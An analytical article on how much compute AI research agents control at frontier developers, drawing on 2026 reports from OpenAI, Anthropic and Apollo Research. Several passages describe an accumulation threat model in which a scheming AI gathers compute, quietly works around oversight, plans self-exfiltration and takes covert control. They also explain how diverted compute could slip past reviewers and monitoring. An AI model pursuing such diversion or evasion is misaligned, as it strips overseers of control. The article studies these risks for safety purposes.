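# Compute budgets for AI agents doing research inside AI developers

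## What a research compute budget is, and the argument about its size

A research compute budget is the amount of computing power, or *compute*, that a *research agent* or a group of them may use. Research agents are AI systems that carry out machine learning tasks over many steps, writing code, starting jobs and reading the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable models, and since 2025 they have been passing parts of their research to these agents. AI companies spend much of their money on compute, and researchers at frontier developers share very large collections of specialised chips. Some people who study AI risk worry that agents' compute budgets will grow very large before anyone knows whether the agents can be trusted with them.

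### What the chips are doing

People count compute in chips, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), in arithmetic operations or in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert operations into dollars like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

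Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches on a real job. The estimate here assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for one common chip, a utilisation of 15 to 35% for ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a job of 10²¹ operations takes about 1,120 chip-hours and costs about $2,250.

A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its training data. A typical experiment changes one thing about that process, trains a small model with the change and another without it, and compares their scores on a test. Some experiments involve no training, only questions put to a finished model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments,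 running them and analysing the results. Running an experiment can mean just starting a program, but a large one can also require spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to know whether deleting duplicate documents from the training data makes a model better. She picks four filter strengths, from none to severe, and trains a small model three times at each strength because scores vary slightly by chance. Each of the twelve runs uses eight chips for ten hours, so the experiment takes 960 chip-hours and costs $1,920 at $2 per chip-hour.

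If the filter helps, her company may test it on bigger models and eventually use it in a final training run, the long and expensive run that produces a model for release. The company then serves the model to customers, which means running it to answer their requests. Engineers call this *inference*, and the amount of it depends mostly on how many customers there are and how much they ask.

*Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses to make models, and *experimental compute* is the part that doesn't go to the final training runs of released models. Experimental compute is most of the total. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about a tenth of that went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and other research. Experiments do somewhat less arithmetic per dollar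 than final runs, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle.

What agents will control may depend more on how compute is allocated than on how much goes to experiments versus final runs. Senior people can decide on a final run in a single meeting, but experimental compute is allocated through many small decisions, which are much easier to delegate.

### Two budgets and three degrees of authority

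Suppose the researcher gives the question about duplicates to an agent. Her company still pays $1,920 for the twelve training runs. Because the agent is itself a model running on chips, the company also pays for *agent inference*, the compute the agent uses to read files and write code. That might cost $300 for this project, again an invented figure.

The agent inference budget limits how many agents can work and for how long, while the experiment budget limits what those agents can train and test. Chan and colleagues note that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel for as long as there is compute to run them on. Public figures are better for agent inference than for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. For experiments, it reports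 only a trend. The number per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's supply of compute had also grown.

An experiment budget can be turned into agent inference. Denain and Wu point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, consists largely of running the model. An agent allowed to start such jobs could in principle put copies of a model to work and record them as research. If those copies ran autonomously without human knowledge or permission, they would be a *rogue deployment*.

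How much an agent can do with an experiment budget depends on how much authority it has over that budget. An agent with the least authority drafts a job request, for example for 960 chip-hours, and the researcher approves, trims or rejects it.

An agent with more authority can launch jobs within a quota. If the hypothetical agent has 5,000 chip-hours a week, it can start the twelve runs at two in the morning, stop the ones that are going badly and add a follow-up. It needs approval only to exceed the quota.

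An agent with the most authority divides compute among projects. It might have 200,000 chip-hours a month to split among forty projects, most of them staffed by other agents, and it could sharply cut compute for duplicate work to double another project's share.

*Discretionary compute* is experimental compute that agents can allocate without a person approving each job, so an agent that can only propose jobs has none. The degrees also differ in how hard *diversion* would be, meaning the use of granted compute for a purpose the grantor did not authorise. An agent that must propose each job has to get a false description past a reviewer every time. An agent with a quota has to stay within it and make its jobs look ordinary to whatever monitoring exists. An agent that divides the compute could create a project of its own, and a person might have to read the monthly allocation quite closely to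 question it.

An agent's authority over compute is separate from its research skill. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. Later writers call these ratings *automation levels* AL0 to AL5. At AL0, the AI contributes nothing. At AL3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction, at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at AL5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. An agent could reach AL4 at writing experiment code without having permission to start a job.

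*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) plots automation and the agents' resources and permissions on separate axes. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It contrasts an agent told to make code run faster on chips with an "automated AI researcher" that could design new kinds of model and work on the alignment of its successors. It identifies the compute that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion as an especially important resource to measure.

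They also split decision-making into *direction-setting*, which is choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run, and *authorisation*, which is approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as an expensive training run. Launching jobs within a quota is direction-setting. Dividing compute among projects involves some of both, because moving enough chips to one project amounts to approving a bigger version of it. They read the public sources available in November 2026 as indicating that people still set the higher-level directions and made the consequential decisions. This is consistent with OpenAI's September account, in which high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote.

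### The argument in five premises

The worry about large budgets can be written out as an argument:

1. Frontier developers spend very large sums on experimental compute.
2. They are handing research to agents.
3. Human approval of each job slows the work, and developers will relax it.
4. The compute that agents then control will exceed anything an AI could otherwise receive or buy.
5. A grant of that size helps a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, to accumulate power.

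The premise about spending is already true, within the error of outside estimates. The premise that research is being handed over to agents is also true, with a qualification about how much "research" covers. Agents do a great deal of the work, while people choose its goals. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had a system able to carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

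The premise about approval is half fact and half forecast. Pistillo and colleagues rest it on Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are work that agents can do and 10 are spent waiting for people. If agents do their part ten times faster, the total falls to 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. Eliminating the waiting would have saved a tenth of the original time, but it would save over half of the new total. Keeping a person in the process therefore accounts for a larger share of the time as everything else gets faster, which will matter to companies in a race. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80%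 of the time, waiting for human input. That figure covers every kind of human input, and approval of compute may be a small part of it.

A decent reply to this is that faster agents do not make chips faster. The twelve runs in the invented example take ten hours each however fast the agent writes code, so ten minutes of review adds little delay. If compute is the scarce resource, having a person decide which jobs deserve it takes little time and may save a lot of compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. The pressure to drop approval is therefore strongest for small, quick jobs and weakest for big ones. Developers could stop requiring approval for small jobs but keep requiring it for big ones for years, in which case agents would have real discretion over much less than the whole budget.

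### Accumulation

Apollo Research had published several parts of this argument a year and a half before *Handoff*. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on *internal deployment* (the use of an AI system inside the company that built it), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observed that frontier developers give their employees massive clusters of chips. They thought it reasonable to assume that AI systems helping to train their successors would also get large amounts of compute. They expected developers to give such systems more autonomy and authority over time, especially if that sped up research. They acknowledged that all this was inference, since there was no public evidence about which resources internal systems could access.

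The primer also describes a version of the *accumulation threat model*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI gathers resources step by step until people can no longer correct it. The reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any ambitious goal. An AI with such a goal therefore has reason to seek them, even if the goal is harmless and nobody built in a desire for power. If its goal conflicts with its developers' and it can plan, it also has reason to hide the conflict. Stix and colleagues call this covert pursuit of misaligned goals scheming. The easiest way for a scheming AI to get resources is to do good work and let people hand them over. The size of these grants matters to the scenario because the early stages need not look like an attack, and a sensible manager might approve each grant.

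In the primer's hypothetical case, developers give an AI the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it harder problems, more resources and more independence. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal questions, and people who argue about its objective or try to change it. It concludes that it needs more resources, that oversight is in its way and that it must protect its objective. Whenever it quietly works around a rule and succeeds, training reinforces the habit. It eventually gains access to data centres, other agents and its own successors, and runs hidden research projects on how to copy itself out of the company. It could eventually take covert control of the company.

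The beginning of that story is easy to believe, because research organisations normally reward good results with larger budgets. The later part is harder to believe, because training has to reinforce evasions that nobody noticed, and the system has to keep a consistent hidden aim for a long time while people replace it with newer models. The primer also gives no figure for the compute, so a reader cannot tell whether the system would need a hundred chips or a hundred thousand.

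For some kinds of harm, the amount of compute may hardly matter. *Handoff* focuses mostly on what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor so that the successor is misaligned too. Corrupting a dataset or a test might take almost no compute, only access to the right files. If that is the main danger, permissions deserve more attention than budgets. But *Handoff* also describes how an agent with authority over research could divert compute to improving its own hacking skills, which would help it get around the company's safeguards.

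Neither Apollo report makes the comparison in premise 4. The primer's threat scenario has an AI acquiring compute inside a company, but the primer doesn't compare that compute with what the AI could get elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues come closer when they single out discretionary compute, but they argue for measuring it because compute limits research progress and having more of it allows more and larger experiments. The five premises are therefore a reconstruction from people who were mostly making other points, and the claim about size still lacks a source.

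It is also the least precise of the five. Agents' discretionary compute is the developer's research compute, multiplied by the share that does not go to final runs, then by the share of the remainder that agents allocate without approval. Nobody outside the companies knows that last share. If it had been 1% at OpenAI in 2024, the agents' discretionary compute would have been worth about $45 million for the year. "An AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one agent or a group. A thousand agents with small quotas hold a great deal of compute together if they share an aim and can coordinate, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to cover groups as well as single agents. Whether $45 million is more than an AI could obtain elsewhere depends on how much money it could get, what chips cost to rent, and how carefully sellers check who is renting.

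## OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher and its agents' use of compute

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hosted a livestream about the company's plans to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took "researcher" to mean an AI that can handle entire research projects by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the intern as a way to speed up the work of human scientists.

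Altman also wanted to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). He added that OpenAI might "totally fail".

OpenAI did not specify what the GPU figure covers. If it covers only the chips that run the agents themselves, Altman was describing a very large number of agents. It could also include the chips for the agents' experiments, or it could be the size of the whole research cluster, only part of which the agents might use. At $2 per chip-hour, running 200,000 chips all year would cost about $3.5 billion, a large part of the roughly $5 billion that Denain and Wu think OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Giving agents that much compute would strongly support the claim that experimental compute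 will be the largest resource anyone entrusts to an AI. But Altman's remark is too vague to count as evidence that OpenAI will do so, and OpenAI didn't mention the number again when it announced that it had met the intern goal.

### The intern

That declaration came on 6 September 2026. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published a post the same weekend about the dangers of faster AI progress, calling on companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules.

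Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the result itself. That criticism is fair, and the definition is also rather loose, because a system meets it if it *can* do such tasks, with no minimum success rate. OpenAI's staff do seem to believe in what they have built. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

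OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed from records of real work, using an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had done what a researcher asked. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The resulting success rates depend on one AI system's judgement of another, and they cover only tasks with a clear outcome, which a lot of research doesn't have.

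Success rates generally rose from January to July. Tasks in which a person stepped in can count as successes, and they made up more than half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour range. The measure counts a one-line correction the same as rescuing a failing task, so it doesn't show how much help the agents needed.

A follow-up report of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating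 the others, the success rate rises even if the agents have not changed.

In October, a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone fell short on about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern works under direction. But it suggests that OpenAI had good practical reasons, besides safety, not to leave an agent unsupervised for a week with a large experiment budget.

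Success also varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when monitoring a training run, which uses little compute beyond the agent's own, but in only 35% when launching one. Launching a run commits chips to it, and a mistake can waste many chip-hours before anyone notices. The figure shows that researchers hand this step to agents, but not whether a person approves the launch.

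### Dollars and running time

Both reports measure how much the agents run. The main figures are these:

| Measure | September report | November report, for October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile researcher's daily use | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per day |

OpenAI calculates the dollar figures by pricing the tokens that a researcher's coding agents use at its API rates, the list prices that outside developers pay. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which models read and write. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that readers can't tell from list prices what OpenAI itself pays to run the agents. List prices are also slightly awkward for tracking growth, because the dollar figure rises when researchers switch from a cheap model to an expensive one, even if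 the agents do no more work.

The growth was uneven. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily use near zero in February, about $50 by April and around $150 in June. It stayed near that level into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports a median of $1,500 in September and a 90th percentile of $11,000. Over the following month, the median rose by 62% and the heaviest users' spending roughly doubled.

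In these reports, OpenAI uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the median researcher may be someone who rarely runs an experiment. The figures also leave out some agent use, because the company's tools change faster than it can track them.

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. To get the figure of 3.1, OpenAI adds up the hours its agents ran across the research organisation, divides by eight, and then divides by the number of days its people worked. A ratio of 3.1 is about 25 hours of running time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Until June, the ratio was below 1.

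eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* and Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) both object to treating the ratio as a measure of research output, because it counts running time. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in the same time. OpenAI largely concedes this. It expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

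The later figure of 5.7 may not be in the same unit as the 3.1. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as 5.7 workdays of agent effort per workday of human labour, which would make the two directly comparable, but Infobae gives it per researcher per *calendar* day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days in seven, the comparable number is 5.7 × 7/5, or about 8. Agent running time per human workday would then have grown about 2.6-fold between mid-August and October, rather than about 1.8-fold. On either reading, the agents ran 11 times as much as in May.

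Much of this growth comes from people running several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's September counts of simultaneous agents include subagents (agents started by other agents), so a researcher with sixteen agents may have launched only a few of them herself.

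Some of the better evidence that agents are useful is that OpenAI's researchers seem to ask other people for technical help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

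Evidence of faster progress is much weaker. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, while Epoch AI's version showed 14 points a year from late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two versions use different benchmarks, so even this small gap may not be real. An elevenfold rise in running time since May could take a while to affect finished models. Agents may also be speeding up work that wasn't limiting progress.

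### Why the $7,000 is not an experiment budget

A researcher at the 90th percentile who used $7,000 of tokens on each of 250 working days would use $1.75 million in a year. If the researcher's agents also ran on weekends and holidays, the total would be about $2.6 million. At October's rate of $23,000 a day, the two totals would be $5.75 million and about $8.4 million. These figures assume that daily use stays flat, though it has not so far, and that list prices are the right prices to use.

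The two percentiles also give a minimum for the total. Out of every 1,000 researchers in October, 100 used at least $23,000 each a day and another 400 used at least $2,400 each. Together they used at least $3.26 million a day, or about $1.2 billion over a full year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 68,000 chips running continuously. At the same rate, a research organisation of 3,000 people would use about 200,000 chips. Altman's "hundreds of thousands" is therefore not absurd as a figure for agent inference, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its list prices, which would lower the number of chips.

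These sums cover only the agents' reading, reasoning and writing, not the experiments they start. When an agent launches a training run, the run takes place on other chips, and the coding-agent figures include only the text the agent produced to launch it. A command of a few dozen tokens could start a run that costs a million dollars, while an agent could spend $7,000 on tokens reading logs without starting anything.

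This makes the two budgets from the hypothetical data-filtering project hard to compare at OpenAI. The ratio in that example was invented. OpenAI's could be much higher or lower, and it probably differs between a team that trains large models and a team that writes software. Readers therefore can't scale up the $7,000 to estimate how much experimental compute the agents direct.

OpenAI counts experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record high in August 2026. The rise may be due to growing use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it may also be due to the company's growing supply of compute, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Separating the two effects would take something like a comparison between teams with the same compute but different access to agents, and OpenAI has not reported one.

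A count of experiments also doesn't measure compute, since a thousand tests on tiny models may use less than a single test on a large one. Agents make small tests easy to set up, so the count could rise quickly while total experimental compute barely changes. If the filtering project's twelve runs count as twelve experiments, splitting work into smaller pieces also raises the number. In August, OpenAI was also restricting training on its newest models for security reasons, so a record number of experiments need not mean a record amount of compute.

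Code volume has the same weakness. OpenAI's code per active contributor had risen several-fold since before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, considers code volume hard to translate into research productivity.

In a survey included in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents are worth a lot of compute to the people who use them, and that these people value a given share of their team's compute more than the same share of its staff. When compute is that scarce, a team has an ordinary reason to watch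 how its agents use it.

### Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

The largest grant of compute to agents that OpenAI has described in any detail was for mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen.

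The effort began on 1 September, after researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They assigned all the open Millennium problems and a few others to a new internal model, which was still in training but already more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. The model ran as groups of agents that could message each other, run code and search a stored copy of the internet.

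Nearly 100 agents settled a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the new result to build on, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that the computer program Lean could check.

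The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post with the same title as OpenAI's, estimates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives gave reporters a figure in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so the estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude. It leaves out the text that the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. At October's rate of $2,400 a day, a median OpenAI researcher would take more than seven years to use $6.5 million.

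The run shows how quickly a frontier developer can give agents millions of dollars' worth of inference when it has a reason to hurry. It started with a rumour about a competitor and took less than a week. The rumour concerned work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* covers the controversy and the result. The run also shows that thousands of agents can work together on a shared problem for days, which bears on whether a thousand small quotas could add up to one large budget.

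This work is a limited precedent for machine learning research. The agents had no training runs to launch, so the grant was almost all inference, and nothing they produced went into a future model's training as part of the task. Lean gave OpenAI an unusually reliable way to check the result. No equivalent check exists for a claim that a new training method works better, and testing such a claim takes more compute. The agents also had little control over their own budget. People chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided when to move agents between problems, so the agents were far from dividing compute among projects themselves. OpenAI says it maintained the monitoring and isolation it uses for all its frontier evaluations throughout.

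### What people still decide

According to OpenAI's September report, people there still choose the research goals and decide which findings deserve more work. They also decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. The decision to scale up matters most for compute, because it moves an idea from a small test to a large one. A person who makes that decision well can limit the damage from many small bad decisions by agents.

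According to the November report, OpenAI asked the people who had built GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, where the main ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of these ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. The people working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

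These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea is hard to divide even between two humans. But the researchers had no obvious reason to play down their own part, so their accounts of help from Codex are fairly believable. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely before scaling it up.

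OpenAI's evidence that agents stay out of higher-level decisions is weaker than it looks, because it measures how much agents write about planning rather than how much they influence decisions. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. The list's "Decide" section covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. But an agent that writes 50,000 lines of code and one sentence recommending which of two projects should get the chips has produced almost no planning text. If its researcher usually follows such recommendations, the agent still has a good deal of influence over the compute budget. To measure that influence, OpenAI would have to count how often people accept agents' proposals and how many chip-hours are allocated as a result.

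## Research agents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how long agents run and what that costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, instead estimates how much of the company's research its model Claude does. It also covers the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Researchers working with Anthropic have also described two experiments in which agents received a research problem and a limited amount of compute. Both involved training models, unlike OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, so they better illustrate how agents use an experiment budget.

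### What it means that Claude "leads"

Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In a hypothetical project on duplicate documents, Claude might write the training code and draw the graphs at AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", while a researcher chose the filter strengths and combined the work. At AL4, or "leads", the researcher would ask whether deleting duplicates helps, and Claude would choose the strengths, run the comparison and write up an answer under her supervision. At AL5, Claude would notice the duplicates, decide that they mattered, test a remedy and put it into use without human involvement.

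By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so AL3 alone made up over 64%. Anthropic found no AL5 work in anything it measured.

Anthropic did the rating itself by having its own models judge Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Claude might rate its own work too generously. The records could also be misleading, because a researcher who rewrites half of Claude's code may never send a message about it.

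If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, generous ratings would have inflated February's figure too, so the rise is more reliable than the level. But the rise may still exaggerate how much Claude changed. A task that needed slightly too much help to qualify as AL4 in February added nothing to that month's figure, and a modest improvement could make the whole task count.

At AL4, people still make the request, supervise, correct the agent and approve what it produces. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people no longer have to make the granular decisions along the way. An agent can lead every step of a task that a person chose and will check, so the 26% doesn't establish their further claim that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, such as safety assessments. But the granular decisions matter a lot for compute, because an agent leading the duplicates project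 would decide how many models to train, how big to make them and when to stop.

The 26% is a share of work, and Claude's share of compute could be very different. If Claude mostly leads debugging and data analysis, this work might involve only a small part of the company's experiments. Pistillo and colleagues raise a related problem with averages. Claude could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and none elsewhere. The index would be about the same in both cases, but in the second, some projects would already have agents choosing experiments, running them and deciding what to try next.

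Anthropic's figures on safety research allow a rough upper limit on the compute involved. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work, and within "AI-driven" research the share was about 12%. Suppose AI-driven research used a fraction *x* of the total, and safety work took a share *s* of the rest. Then

$$0.12x + s(1-x) = 0.06$$

Since *s* can't be negative, *x* is at most 0.5, so on this reading AI-driven research used no more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. This holds only if AI-driven research is a subset of the total, and press accounts differ on what the 12% covers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6 to 12% as a range that depends on the type of research. "AI-driven" also doesn't mean that agents could use the compute without asking.

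Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, counting only its most-used internal platform. Some would have been waiting for a person. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If all 30,000 agents ran continuously, each made about one decision every 80 seconds. Most of these decisions are presumably trivial, like opening a file, but there are too many for people to approve one by one.

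More recent evidence suggests that the agents are helping. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

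### An $18,000 grant

In the first experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) asked agents how to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. The question matters for safety because people may eventually have to supervise models more capable than they are. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was another Qwen model with 4 billion.

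The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, according to Anthropic. Nine agents took part, according to an online summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*. They worked for 800 hours in total, and the tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

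The $18,000 comes to about $2,000 per agent, and each agent ran for about 89 of the 120 hours available. Even if the whole sum had gone on chips at $2 per chip-hour, it would have covered only about 75 chips for the five days. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost $18,000 every two minutes.

Within this small budget, the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* on a project, apparently this one, in which "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". But Pistillo and colleagues use "direction-setting" to include choosing experiments, which the agents did in that project. People still chose the problem and how to score it.

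The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents, which had roughly seven times as many hours. Two people each working seven eight-hour days put in about 112 hours. Still, extra hours alone don't guarantee an improvement as large as the one from 0.23 to 0.97.

It is less clear that the agents found something useful for larger models. According to the same online summary, the winning method gained only half a point on a production Claude model, which was not statistically significant. If that is right, the agents may have found a method specific to two small models. Finding methods that work on large models would require experiments on large models, which cost much more, so a developer that liked the first result would have a reason to make the next grant bigger.

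### Half an hour on one chip

The second experiment, in August 2026, set a tighter limit on each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user disagrees |
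| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
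| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. An agent would choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. An approved method got about 30 minutes of training time on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four agents working on the same failure could build on it.

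The overall score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, it measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new model had closed, and then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes the whole gap on one test but none of it on another scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by mastering a single test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

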